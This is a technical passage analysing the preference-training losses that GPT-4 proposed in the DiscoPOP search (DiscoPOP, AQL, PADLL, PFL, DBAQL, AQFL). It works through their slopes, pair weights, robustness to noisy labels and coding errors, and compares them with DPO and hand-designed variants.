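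Either of two small code changes would remove the dip while still blending the two losses. One is to restore the β that GPT-4 left out of the sigmoid. Without it, the weight switches 20 times faster than it would if it depended on u. With w = σ(u), the loss simplifies to (1 − s)(1 − log s), where s = σ(u). This function decreases everywhere, has a slope of −0.67 at zero, and is convex wherever u is above about −2.25, which is a margin of −45. For intermediate speeds, let w = σ(u/τ), where τ = 0.05 gives DiscoPOP and τ = 1 gives the loss above. The slope at zero is then −0.75 + 0.0767/τ, which is negative once τ exceeds 0.102, and the dip disappears at about τ = 0.11.

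The other change is to the height of the curves. Tang and colleagues plot the logistic loss divided by log 2, so that it equals 1 at zero like the hinge and exponential losses. This scaling doesn't change which model minimizes the DPO loss. In DiscoPOP it would close the gap between the two curves at zero, and the slope there would be −0.86 with no dip on either side. Constants and scale factors that don't matter in a single loss or a fixed mixture change the shape of a margin-dependent mixture, because the changing weight multiplies them. There is no preference-based reason for the particular heights that GPT-4 blended.

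Hugging Face's trainer includes DiscoPOP as a built-in loss with an adjustable τ that defaults to 0.05. The trainer's default β is 0.1, twice the value used in the search. Because the loss is a fixed function of u, doubling β halves the width of the dip, which then spans margins from −1.19 to 0.72. Raising τ to 0.2 would give a loss that decreases everywhere and has a slope of −0.37 at zero, though it would still be called DiscoPOP.

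### How training gets past the peak

Under DiscoPOP, every pair starts at ρ = 0, to the left of the loss's peak at ρ = 1.44. If each pair had its own margin and training moved it downhill in small steps, they would all settle at ρ = −2.37, and the model would learn to slightly prefer the rejected answers. The trained models did learn the intended preferences, so something in training moves most pairs past the peak.

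Lu and colleagues suggest that the non-convex stretch might help by introducing a curriculum or randomness, but they do not elaborate. A plausible mechanism is that the margins spread apart during training. All pairs share the same parameters, so a step computed on one batch shifts the margins of other pairs by different amounts. If half the pairs have margins of −1 and half have margins of +1, the average slope is +0.47 and training still moves the wrong way. If the margins have spread to −5 and +5, the average slope is −0.63, a stronger push in the right direction than DPO gives at the start. Answers often have hundreds of tokens, each adding to the log-probability, so very little training produces a spread this large. No published experiment has tested this explanation.

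The peak becomes harder to pass as β shrinks, because the turning points move outward. At β = 0.01 the peak is at a margin of 7.2, and Lu and colleagues attribute a failed run at that setting to the minimum on the peak's left.

### Does the dip catch noisy pairs?

Lu and colleagues suggest that the dip might hold pairs with noisy or wrong labels, so that training does not keep trying to fit them. They examined an experiment in which GPT-2, a small older model, learned to continue film reviews from the IMDb site in a positive tone. On the DiscoPOP curve, 1.35% of the training pairs fell between the minimum and the maximum. A separate sentiment classifier had scored every review, so they could measure how different the two answers in each pair were. The average difference was 0.98 for pairs between the minimum and the maximum and 3.90 for all others. Lu and colleagues take this as support for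 their hypothesis, since the answers in the dip pairs were much harder to tell apart.

The comparison group weakens that inference. It combines the pairs below the minimum (6.22% of the data set) with those above the maximum (92.43%). The paper's table gives average differences of 4.09 for the pairs below and 1.14 for the pairs above, but these two values seem to be swapped. Weighted by group size, the printed averages give 1.32 for the whole data set, whereas exchanging them gives 3.86, the figure the paper reports. After the exchange, the pairs below the minimum have an average difference of 1.14, close to the 0.98 of the pairs in the dip (the paper's p-value for this comparison is 4.29%).

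The hard pairs are therefore the ones whose margins training failed to raise, whether or not they sit between the turning points. DPO would probably produce the same pattern, because a model has more trouble raising the margin when the two answers are nearly alike. A DPO run on the same data would show whether the dip adds anything, but Lu and colleagues do not report one.

The trap includes pairs below the minimum as well as those between the turning points, because the loss pushes the lower pairs up toward −2.37 and no further. It therefore covers every margin below 1.44, which is 7.57% of the IMDb pairs, but it is shallow. A mislabeled pair that the rest of the data has driven to a margin of −10 gets a slope of −0.62, the same as DPO's to two decimals. At very negative margins, DiscoPOP is the logistic loss, whose push approaches full strength as the margin worsens, while the push from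 the Savage loss approaches zero.

A trap of this sort also lowers the model's measured accuracy. Trainers usually log accuracy as the share of pairs with a positive margin, meaning the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, so a pair stuck at a margin of −2.37 counts as an error. Lu and colleagues compared the training statistics of DPO, SLiC, PADLL and DiscoPOP in the original search task and found that DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy. They note that such statistics are only weakly related to the MT-Bench scores.

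*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* proves that a margin loss f is robust to noisy labels if f(u) + f(−u) is a constant K, a condition DiscoPOP does not meet. If annotators flip a share ε of the labels at random, the average loss on a pair becomes (1 − ε)·f(u) + ε·f(−u), which equals (1 − 2ε)·f(u) + εK. As long as ε is below one half, the noisy loss ranks all models in the same order as the clean loss, so the best model stays the same. The paper extends the result to one-sided errors, such as an annotator who favors GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's whatever their quality, by showing that these are equivalent to random flips at some average rate. For DiscoPOP, f(u) + f(−u) is 1.69 at u = 0, 1.61 at u = 0.25 and 3.10 at u = 3, so the proof does not show that DiscoPOP resists noise.

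### AQL

AQL blends the logistic loss with the hinge loss H and gives the hinge loss more weight as the margin u grows. The weight on the hinge loss is v = σ(u − 0.05m), where m depends slightly on the batch average but always stays between 0.495 and 0.505. GPT-4 calls the starting value of m, 0.5, "the median quantile" in its code comments, but the code treats m as a margin by subtracting 0.05m from u. At the starting value, this subtraction shifts the weight curve by only 0.025 along u.

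The derivative has the same form as DiscoPOP's:

f′ = (1 − v)·L′ + v·H′ + v′·(H − L).

At zero the gap H − L is 0.307, the same as in DiscoPOP, because the hinge and exponential losses both equal 1 there. Unlike in DiscoPOP, GPT-4 multiplied the margin by β inside the sigmoid in AQL, so v′ is 0.25, whereas DiscoPOP's w′ is 5. The extra term v′(H − L) is therefore only 0.077, and the slope is −0.253 − 0.494 + 0.077 = −0.67. The curvature at zero is 0.127 − 0.250 + 0.001 = −0.12, so AQL is not convex and lies outside the GPO family.

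AQL always decreases as the margin grows, so it never pushes a pair the wrong way. Since H − L is always less than 1, the extra term in the slope is smaller than v(1 − v), which is less than the v that the hinge loss subtracts. Above u = 1 the hinge loss is zero, and AQL is the logistic loss times a shrinking weight, so it still falls. AQL is concave from a margin of about −10 to the hinge's corner at 20. Its slope steepens from −0.64 to −0.86 over this range, then weakens abruptly to −0.14 beyond the corner. The pairs in this range that get the strongest push are therefore those that have almost reached the hinge's target.

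| Loss | Weights | Slope at u = 0 | Curvature at u = 0 | Falls everywhere? | GPO family? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | single loss | −0.50 | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| CELL | fixed | −0.75 | 0.625 | yes | yes |
| AQL (with m = 0.5) | margin-dependent | −0.67 | −0.12 | yes | no |
| DiscoPOP | margin-dependent | +0.78 | −4.4 | no | no |

Researchers have also built losses like this by hand. One part of *SLIME* (2026) multiplies a hinge loss by a sigmoid, and both factors depend on the gap between the trained model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers. The hinge sets a target beyond which the loss is exactly zero, and the sigmoid reduces the loss as the gap approaches and passes a softer target. In effect, this is a margin-dependent mixture of the hinge loss and zero. Both factors shrink as the gap widens, so the loss never pushes the model toward the rejected answer. Like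 AQL, it is non-convex, in its case when the gap is far enough below the hinge's target. SLIME leaves out the reference model, so its gap measures the model's current preference, and the product isn't strictly a margin loss. SLIME appeared well after GPT-4's losses, so it isn't evidence that AQL copied an earlier design.

### What "a blend of known losses" rules out

In their conclusion, Lu and colleagues suggest that a good preference loss may need to be a blend of logistic and exponential losses. For a fixed mixture, this description is informative, because a single number then determines the whole function. If the weight can vary freely with the margin, the description says very little. Take any function g that lies between L and E at every u, and set

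w(u) = (g(u) − L(u)) / (E(u) − L(u)).

The weight w is always between 0 and 1, and (1 − w)·L + w·E equals g exactly. Any function between L and E can be written as a blend of the two.

The hinge loss, which SLiC uses, is an example. It never rises above the exponential loss, and it is above the logistic loss wherever u is less than log(e − 1), about 0.54. So for every margin below 10.8 at β = 0.05, SLiC is a blend of DPO and the exponential loss, with a weight of 1 on the exponential loss at u = 0 and 0.49 at u = −1, but this does not explain SLiC. The weight (1 + sin(100u))/2 gives a blend of the same two losses that rises and falls about once every 1.3 units of margin, and pairs can get stuck in each valley. If the weights need not add up to 1, the blend need not even lie between the two losses, because any positive function is the logistic loss multiplied by some varying weight.

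The description also leaves out the slope, which is what training uses. In a fixed mixture with weights that add up to 1, the slope lies between the slopes of the parts. At zero, the two losses in DiscoPOP have slopes of −0.5 and −1, but DiscoPOP's slope is +0.78. Whether a blend behaves like its parts depends on how fast the weight changes and how far apart the two curves are where it changes.

More exactly, DiscoPOP is the logistic loss at margins below about −5 and the exponential loss above about 5, with a step up of roughly 0.3 joining the two falling curves. Lu and colleagues argue that the exponential part emphasizes large positive margins more strongly. The exponential loss's slope is 1 + exp(−u) times the logistic loss's, so the extra emphasis at positive margins is less than a factor of two and fades as the margin grows. At β = 0.05, the slope is 1.78 times as steep at a margin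 of 5, 1.55 times at 12 and only 1.05 times at 60.

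## Reweighting of training pairs

Training uses only the slope of a margin loss, so any two margin losses differ only in how much weight they give each pair. The clearest example is PADLL, a discovered loss that halves the weight of some pairs.

### One direction per pair

Let ∇ stand for the list of derivatives with respect to all the model's parameters. The chain rule gives

∇f(βρ) = β·f′(βρ)·∇ρ, where ∇ρ = ∇c − ∇r.

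The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities drop out of ∇ρ. The direction ∇ρ depends on the current model, the prompt and the two answers, but not on f. The loss contributes only the pair weight, −f′(u). A positive weight raises the pair's margin, a negative weight lowers it, and a weight of zero leaves the pair out of the step. The weight is σ(−u) for the logistic loss, 2(1 − u) for the squared loss, and exp(−u) for the exponential loss. For the hinge loss, it is 1 below the corner and 0 above it.

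| Loss | u = −2 | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 | 1 | corner (0 in PyTorch) | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | 6 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Exponential | 7.39 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Every margin loss can be described as DPO with other weights, so this description does not set a discovered loss apart. IPO is DPO with each pair's gradient multiplied by 2(1 − u)(1 + exp(u)), which is 4 at u = 0 and −84 at u = 3. SLiC is DPO with a multiplier of 2 at u = 0 and 0 beyond u = 1. Conversely, any reasonable curve of weights defines a margin loss, which can be found by integrating the curve and changing the sign. A loss belongs to the GPO family if its weight is positive at zero and never rises as the margin grows. DiscoPOP's weight is negative around zero, and it fails both conditions.

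Different weights still produce different models because a training step adds up many pairs, and each pair has its own ∇ρ. In a batch with one pair at u = −2 and another at u = 1, DPO weights the first pair about 3 times as heavily as the second, the exponential loss weights it 20 times as heavily, and IPO gives the second pair zero weight. The summed gradients point in different directions even though each pair's own direction is the same under all three losses.

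A margin loss also does not depend on how much better the chosen answer was. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), a paper on routing-style problems where every solution has a known reward, illustrates this with two pairs. In one, the rewards differ by 10 and the model favors neither solution. In the other, they differ by only 0.01, but the model strongly favors the slightly worse solution. The logistic weights are about 0.5 and 0.92, so the pair with the much smaller reward difference gets nearly twice the weight.

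Some methods do change the direction of a pair's gradient. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so ∇ρ is a sum of token gradients, and weighting the tokens unequally changes its direction. *PORT* (2026) does this, and criticizes earlier noise-robust methods for assigning a single number to each pair when only some of the tokens may be wrong. The identity also fails for Paired KTO and SquaredPO, which treat the two answers separately. Weights that depend on the whole batch keep the direction only if the software treats them as constants when differentiating.

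### PADLL

In the run that Lu and colleagues print, the proposal just before PADLL multiplied the logistic loss by powers of 0.9 to favor what GPT-4 called more recent samples. The code had no record of time, so it used each pair's position in the batch instead. With two pairs per processor, the first pair got 0.9 times the weight of the second, whichever pairs they were. The constant 0.9 in PADLL is probably left over from this proposal.

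GPT-4 then proposed giving less weight to choices "heavily mismatched with the reference" because they "could be outliers or errors". But its code counts any pair with a negative margin as a mismatch, so margins of −0.1 and −100 both cut the factor on the logistic loss from 0.9 to 0.45. A negative margin means that the trained model has shifted against the label since training began, not necessarily that it ranks the pair wrongly.

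As written, the function jumps from 0.45 × 0.693 = 0.312 just below a zero margin to 0.9 × 0.693 = 0.624 at zero. It doesn't return to 0.312 until u = 0.88, a margin of 17.6. A procedure that minimized this function could halve the loss on every pair at the start by moving all the margins slightly in the wrong direction.

Gradient training doesn't do this, because automatic differentiation, the method by which PyTorch computes gradients, ignores the jump. The test "is the margin below zero?" returns 0 or 1 and passes no derivative back, so PyTorch treats the factor of 0.9 or 0.45 as a constant. The pair weight is 0.9·σ(−u) at margins of zero or more and 0.45·σ(−u) below. The loss that has exactly these slopes is

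- 0.9·L(u) for u ≥ 0
- 0.45·L(u) + 0.312 for u < 0.

Training follows this loss, which is continuous and decreases everywhere. The loss is convex on each side of zero, but not overall, because its slope drops from −0.225 to −0.45 as the margin rises through zero. PADLL is therefore a margin loss outside the GPO family.

The logged loss values in a PADLL run can be misleading. When a pair's margin falls from 0 to −1, the logged loss falls from 0.624 to 0.323, even though the model is doing worse on that pair.

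PADLL also depends on the switch being abrupt. Suppose GPT-4 had written a smooth version, 0.45·(1 + σ(ρ))·L(u), which has almost the same values away from zero. PyTorch would differentiate the factor as well, and the slope at zero would be 0.675 × (−0.5) + 2.25 × 0.693 = +1.22. Training would start in the wrong direction, as it does with DiscoPOP. Programmers usually avoid this by treating the weight as a constant during differentiation.

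GPT-4's next proposal kept the rule but moved the switch from a margin of 0 to 0.2, a shift of 0.01 in u. It scored 7.61 against PADLL's 7.94. The difference is probably noise, because the two losses are nearly identical once the margins have spread by a few units.

### Why the 0.9 hardly matters

Lu and colleagues trained with the AdamW optimizer, so multiplying the whole loss by 0.9 has little effect on training. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and it moves the parameter by the learning rate times m/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the loss by 0.9 multiplies both m and √v by 0.9, so the factor cancels. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, but that operation doesn't use the gradient. The cancellation is not quite exact because ε stays fixed and many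 training recipes cap the length of the gradient.

PADLL with factors of 0.9 and 0.45 therefore trains almost exactly like PADLL with factors of 1 and 0.5. Lu and colleagues also give a general form with two free constants, one for each side of zero, and only their ratio matters. The 2:1 ratio doesn't cancel because it changes some pairs' gradients and not others'.

The same reasoning applies to the table of pair weights. IPO's weight at u = 0 is 2, four times DPO's, but this makes almost no difference under AdamW. On the first step, when every margin is zero, DPO, IPO, SLiC, the exponential loss and PADLL all move the model in nearly the same way. They differ later because their weight curves have different shapes. Dividing each weight by its value at u = 0 puts the curves on a common scale.

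### Focal loss and its reverse

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal et al., 2017) introduced focal loss, the best-known loss that reweights cases by how well the model does on them. It was designed for finding objects in photographs. The detector checks about 100,000 candidate locations per image, nearly all of them empty background, and the many easy cases outweigh the few informative ones in the total loss. Focal loss multiplies the logistic loss, −log p, by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. At γ = 2, the value that worked best, this divides the loss by 100 for a case with p = 0.9, but by at most 4 for a case the model gets wrong.

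Replacing p with σ(u) turns focal loss into a preference loss that concentrates on pairs with negative margins, which PADLL downweights. Lin and colleagues say that focal loss does the "opposite" of robust losses, which reduce the influence of outliers. By this distinction, PADLL belongs with the robust losses.

GPT-4 wrote a focal version of the logistic loss four scored proposals before PADLL, citing object detection. It scored 7.84, below DPO, but GPT-4 still concluded that prioritizing hard examples had some merit. In its comments on PADLL, GPT-4 didn't mention that the new loss reverses this idea.

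In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) deliberately reverse focal loss. They multiply the DPO loss by p^γ, with γ = 0.05, so that pairs the model ranks wrongly count for less. Their reason differs from GPT-4's. They cite evidence that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs even though it gives them the most weight, so that weight is largely wasted whether or not the labels are right. FocalPO appeared months after GPT-4's losses and does not cite them.

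Differentiating the FocalPO loss gives the pair weight (1 − p)·p^γ·(1 + γ·log p). Liu and colleagues describe this as a bell curve with its peak near a zero margin. At γ = 0.05 the peak is at about u = −2.2, or a margin of −220 with their β of 0.01. The weight turns negative below u = −20, though few pairs should have margins that low. Within the usual range, FocalPO's weight stays close to DPO's. At u = −2 it is 80% of DPO's, while PADLL's is 45%.

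On Llama 3 (8B), FocalPO won 54.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of single-turn answers, after a correction for answer length, and DPO won 48.2%. On Mistral (7B), the figures were 22.5% and 20.6%. Liu and colleagues also tried the ordinary focal direction, which puts extra weight on misranked pairs, and it did worse than DPO. This supports PADLL's direction, but the comparison is uneven because they reweighted pairs much more strongly in the ordinary direction (γ = 1) than in the reverse (γ = 0.05).

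### Losses for noisy labels

GPT-4's stated reason for PADLL was wrong labels, and several variants of DPO address these directly. Two of them assume that annotators flipped a known share ε of the labels. Conservative DPO (cDPO) smooths the labels, giving (1 − ε)·L(u) + ε·L(−u). Robust DPO (rDPO) instead subtracts the expected effect of the flips, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its formula as

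[(1 − ε)·L(u) − ε·L(−u)]/(1 − 2ε).

Since L(−u) = L(u) + u, cDPO simplifies to L(u) + εu and rDPO to L(u) − εu/(1 − 2ε). Each is the DPO loss plus a linear term, so both are convex. Both also slope downward at zero when ε is below one half, so they belong to the GPO family. cDPO subtracts ε from every pair's weight, and rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to it.

The next table compares the shapes, with ε = 0.2 for cDPO and rDPO, γ = 2 for focal loss and γ = 0.05 for FocalPO. Each entry is a loss's pair weight divided by its weight at u = 0.

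| Loss | u = −5 | u = −2 | u = 1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.99 | 1.76 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Focal loss | 3.51 | 3.61 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| cDPO | 2.64 | 2.27 | 0.23 | −0.51 |
| rDPO | 1.59 | 1.46 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| FocalPO | 1.24 | 1.52 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| PADLL | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Savage | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

cDPO increases the relative weight of pairs whose labels may be flipped, although *PORT* describes it as reducing their influence. It subtracts a constant from each pair's weight, which takes proportionally more from pairs the model already ranks correctly. The misranked pairs, where wrong labels tend to collect, therefore gain relative weight. cDPO does limit confidence, because at ε = 0.2 it pushes a pair back once u exceeds 1.39.

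GPT-4 produced a cDPO loss by accident in the printed run. After the automatic test rejected its first label-smoothing loss, it submitted a corrected one, which scored 6.425, the lowest in the run. GPT-4 concluded that label smoothing may not suit preference training, but a coding mistake more likely caused the low score. The second half of the corrected loss has a target of 0 where it needs a target of 1, so the loss equals 0.45·L(u) + 0.55·L(−u). This is cDPO with an assumed flip rate of 55%. Its pair weight at u = 0 is −0.05, so it trained the model to slightly prefer the rejected answers.

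Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested these methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They flipped 10% to 30% of about 20,000 labels at random and used a separate reward model to compare each resulting model with a DPO model trained on clean labels. With 30% flipped, DPO won 34.5% of the comparisons, rDPO 40.0% and cDPO 29.9%, though rDPO and cDPO were given the true flip rate. The losses that put less relative weight on misranked pairs did better, which matches the order in the table. The three losses also differ at large positive margins, so the result doesn't isolate the cause.

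Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, is the closest to PADLL in structure. It keeps full weight on every pair where the model agrees with the label and lowers the weight only where the model contradicts it. It won 55.1% of comparisons at the 30% flip rate, about the same as PLC-DPO (54.0%), another recent method that corrects individual pairs. RW-DPO differs from PADLL in three ways that bear on GPT-4's reasoning. It first trains a model with plain DPO, so that a contradiction carries some information. It tolerates mild disagreement, cutting weight only when the scaled margin is more than 0.85 robust standard deviations below zero. It also cuts more as the contradiction grows, and can reverse the label when the contradiction is large enough.

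Even with these precautions, negative margins were a poor guide to wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and at most half of the pairs it flagged had wrong labels. PADLL flags every pair with a negative margin, starting in the first steps, when the margins reflect little more than which batches came first.

Other recent methods base the weight on something other than the margin. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose margins change a lot when the model moves slightly along the current batch's direction, and reports that mislabeled pairs are overrepresented among them. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns the weighting function during training. This is also a search over weights, but it adjusts a function numerically, whereas GPT-4 proposed formulas.

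### What PADLL shares with earlier work

PADLL rests on a decades-old idea in statistics, that a loss should discount cases the model gets badly wrong because their labels may be bad. The Savage loss applied this idea earlier, and it matches GPT-4's description of PADLL better than GPT-4's own code does. At u = −5, the Savage loss's relative weight has dropped to 0.05, while PADLL's has risen back to 0.99. So among the pairs it discounts, PADLL pushes hardest on the worst mismatches.

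Multiplying the logistic loss by one of two constants is just as familiar. Lin and colleagues describe it as a common remedy when one class is rare. In their description the constant depends on the class, while in PADLL it depends on the sign of the margin.

None of the earlier losses discussed here makes a fixed cut in weight that begins at a margin of exactly zero. This rule is also the hardest part of PADLL to justify by GPT-4's argument about errors. Luo and colleagues prove that, if half the labels are flipped and the true scaled margin of a pair is known to be d, the best guess about whether its label is flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)). At β = 0.05, a margin of −2 gives d = −0.1 and an error rate of 47.5%, barely better than a coin toss, yet PADLL has already halved the pair's weight.

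## Losses that use more than one pair's margin

PADLL, CELL and DiscoPOP use only one number per pair, the margin ρ. The other four discovered losses use more. PFL also depends on which of the two answers is currently more probable under the trained model. AQL, AQFL and DBAQL use averages or spreads of the margins in the batch, so the loss on one pair depends on which other pairs are on the same processor. None of the four is strictly a margin loss, but AQL and DBAQL train almost exactly like one.

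### PFL

The reference model's gap, g = c₀ − r₀, is the amount by which it favors the chosen answer before training. The trained model's gap is then c − r = ρ + g. PFL uses half the logistic loss when the trained model's gap is positive and twice the hinge loss when it is not, so it switches formula at ρ = −g. Because the reference model is frozen, g is fixed for each pair, and PFL gives each pair its own function of the margin, with a switch point that depends on the reference model.

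GPT-4's comments in the code describe the purpose as putting more emphasis on incorrect predictions. PFL does this at the start of training, when a pair that the model ranks wrongly gets a push of 2 on its margin and a pair that it ranks correctly gets 0.25. But the hinge loss stops pushing at a margin of 1, because GPT-4 left β out of the formula. The example pair has g = −25, so the model ranks it correctly only when ρ exceeds 25. PFL pushes the pair's margin from 0 to 1 and then stops, although the model still ranks the pair wrongly by 24 units of log-probability. After that, only the pushes on other pairs can raise its margin further.

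The missing β has a similar effect on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At a margin of 5, the gradient from PFL's logistic branch is only 1.3% of its value at a margin of 0, while DPO's gradient at β = 0.05 is still 88% of its value there. PFL as GPT-4 wrote it keeps the model about as close to the reference as DPO would at β = 1. This may be why it had the lowest win rates against GPT-4 of all the losses that Lu and colleagues compared on AlpacaEval 2.0.

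As with PADLL, automatic differentiation ignores the jump at the switch, and training follows the slopes on either side. For any pair with g of −1 or more, these slopes never get steeper as the margin rises, so the curve that training follows is convex and decreasing at a margin of zero, and PFL acts like a member of the GPO family. For a pair with g below −1, the push is zero for margins between 1 and −g and then becomes positive again, which breaks convexity. The new push is small, though, at most 0.13 and less than a billionth for the example pair.

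### Statistics from two pairs

Lu and colleagues trained with two pairs per processor and added up gradients from 8 such batches on each of 8 processors, so each of the roughly 110 updates used 128 pairs. But a mean or variance inside the loss function covers only two pairs, which are usually unrelated because the data is shuffled.

#### AQL

The batch affects AQL only through m, which stays between 0.495 and 0.505. The batch can therefore move the switch from logistic to hinge loss by at most 0.00025 in scaled margin in either direction, which changes the blending weight by less than 0.0001. PyTorch also backpropagates through the average, but that gradient is thousands of times smaller than the direct one. Fixing m at 0.5 would make AQL a margin loss, with no detectable difference in its results.

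#### DBAQL

DBAQL, the discovered loss with the highest MT-Bench score, gives the logistic loss a weight of w = σ(var ρ) and the exponential loss the rest. For two pairs the variance is half the squared difference between their margins, so w rises quickly:

| Difference between the two margins | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the logistic loss | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.881 | 0.989 | 0.9997 |

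Once the two margins are 4 units apart, DBAQL is the logistic loss L(u/0.9), which is DPO with β = 0.0556 instead of 0.05. Log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens in long answers, so margins probably spread this far within the first updates. DBAQL, the best discovered loss, is therefore DPO with a slightly higher β for most of training. GPT-4 had already generated a loss called temperature scaling, which is DPO with half the usual β and scored 7.869.

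The early updates are less ordinary because they can lower a pair's margin. The code differentiates through the variance, and a higher variance moves weight from the exponential loss, which is 1 at zero, to the logistic loss, which is 0.693 there. DBAQL therefore falls when the two margins move apart. If the margins are +1 and −1, the direct pushes on the two pairs are 0.58 and 0.62, both upward. The push through the variance is 2.58 upward on the higher pair and 2.58 downward on the lower one, so the lower pair's margin falls. This happens when the margins differ by about 0.25 to 2.9 units. The variance pushes spread the margins without changing their average.

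This push has the same source as DiscoPOP's wrong-way slope, the difference in height between the two blended curves.

#### AQFL

The batch has the most lasting influence in AQFL, which blends the logistic and hinge losses according to how far a pair's margin is from a threshold a. The two losses have equal shares at the threshold, and the logistic share grows with distance, reaching 95% at 30 units.

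Despite the word "quantile" in its name, the threshold is not a quantile of the margins. GPT-4's code multiplies their standard deviation by the average of σ(−ρ), which is close to the share of pairs with a negative margin, and then mixes in a small constant. With two pairs whose margins are more than a few units from zero, this leaves three cases:

- both margins positive: a is about 0.05, and the other pair has no influence
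- one positive, one negative: a is about a third of the difference between the margins
- both negative: a is about two thirds of the difference

The example pair has a margin of 12. If the other pair has a margin of 40, the example pair gets a push of 0.49. If the other pair has a margin of −20, the threshold moves to 10.7 and the push becomes 0.66. An unrelated prompt has made the push about a third stronger for the same pair under the same model. DPO would give 0.35 in both cases.

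The code also differentiates through the threshold, so the gradient of one pair's loss moves the other pair's margin too. Over the whole batch, the step is still a sum of the pairs' directions ∇ρ, with weights that depend on both margins.

AQFL and DBAQL don't work with one pair per processor, because PyTorch returns "not a number" for the variance of a single value. Adding more pairs per processor changes the statistics and therefore the loss. This makes batch size another setting of the loss for an AQFL user, whereas a DPO user can choose it to fit the available memory.

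### How often GPT-4 left the margin

The one full run that Lu and colleagues print contains 18 proposals. Four failed the automatic test and 14 received a score. Of those 14, ten are functions of the margin alone and four are not:

| Proposal | What it uses besides the margin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss with an "adaptive margin" | the gaps c − r and c₀ − r₀, and their signs | 7.519 |
| Logistic loss with decaying weights | the pair's position in the batch | 7.872 |
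| Logistic loss with a "reinforced margin" | the two answers' log-ratios, separately | 7.525 |
| Certainty-scaled logistic loss | the size of each log-ratio, and the gap c − r | 7.331 |

The ten margin losses average a score of 7.63, with a median of 7.72 and a best score of 7.94 (PADLL). The other four average 7.56, with a median of 7.52 and a best of 7.87. Excluding the miscoded label-smoothing loss, which scored 6.425, raises the margin losses' average to 7.76.

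Counting the failures, GPT-4 used more than the margin in 7 of 18 proposals. Three of those 7 didn't run, compared with 1 of the 11 others. One of the failures, a "triplet" loss, subtracts c − r₀ from c − c₀. The trained model's log-probability c cancels, leaving a constant that training can't change.

The four losses that ran are weaker evidence about losses outside the margin than their averages suggest, because the code often did not do what GPT-4 described. GPT-4 described the adaptive margin as penalizing confident mistakes. But the code subtracts |c − r| − |c₀ − r₀| from the margin, so whenever the trained model favors the chosen answer, c − r cancels out and the gradient is exactly zero. Pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly therefore had no effect on the first step.

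The certainty-scaled loss has a more serious problem because it starts at its minimum. It multiplies a logistic loss by the average distance the two log-probabilities have moved from the reference. This distance is zero at the start of training, so the loss is zero too, and any movement raises it. A model trained on this loss should stay close to where it began, and its score of 7.331 may be little more than its score before preference training.

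Decaying weights, the best of the four, is DPO with each pair randomly weighted by 0.9 or 1. It scored 7.872, close to DPO's 7.8875, as expected. GPT-4's first proposal is much closer to DPO but scored lower, at 7.709. It subtracts 0.1 from the margin, which at β = 0.05 moves u by 0.005 and changes the size of each pair's gradient by about 0.25%.

Nothing in the formula can explain a drop of 0.18 from DPO's score. The drop is twice the best discovered loss's lead over DPO, and it roughly shows how much two runs of nearly the same loss can differ. The difference of 0.07 between the averages of ten losses and four losses is well within that range. Sun, Zhang and colleagues at Nvidia had the same trouble with MT-Bench in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), where they trained three times on each of two data sets. The models' average reward on new prompts separated the two data sets,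 but their MT-Bench scores varied too much to do so.

### Hand-designed losses outside the margin

Researchers had also designed losses that use more than one pair's margin. Paired KTO, the batch-dependent loss in GPT-4's first prompt, compares each chosen answer's log-ratio with the batch average for rejected answers, and each rejected answer's log-ratio with the batch average for chosen answers. It replaces any negative average with zero before making these comparisons.

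Other designs drop the reference model. SimPO (simple preference optimization) divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens. *AMaPO* (2025) gives its loss as

L(β·c/n − β·r/k − C),

where n and k are the lengths of the chosen and the rejected answer and C is a positive constant. Suppose the chosen answer of the example pair has 80 tokens and the rejected one 60. Per token, their log-probabilities are −112/80 = −1.40 and −99/60 = −1.65. By SimPO's measure the model favors the chosen answer, while PFL's test, which uses the totals, finds that it favors the rejected one.

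*AMaPO* also rewrites DPO in a form that is easier to compare with PFL. DPO's u is β(c − r) minus β(c₀ − r₀), so DPO trains the model's gap to exceed a target that the reference model sets for each pair. SimPO replaces this target with the same constant for every pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives pair i its own target mᵢ, with the loss log(1 + exp(−(u − mᵢ))). It proves that this loss, divided by log 2, is never below the ramp loss, which is 1 for any pair with u ≤ 0 and falls linearly to 0 at u = mᵢ, so lowering the loss also limits how many pairs the model ranks wrongly. PFL has a pair-specific switch too, but GPT-4 gave no argument for its location, and the pushes on either side of it don't match. *SLIME* is closer to PFL in that it uses the trained model's current gap, but it does so smoothly.

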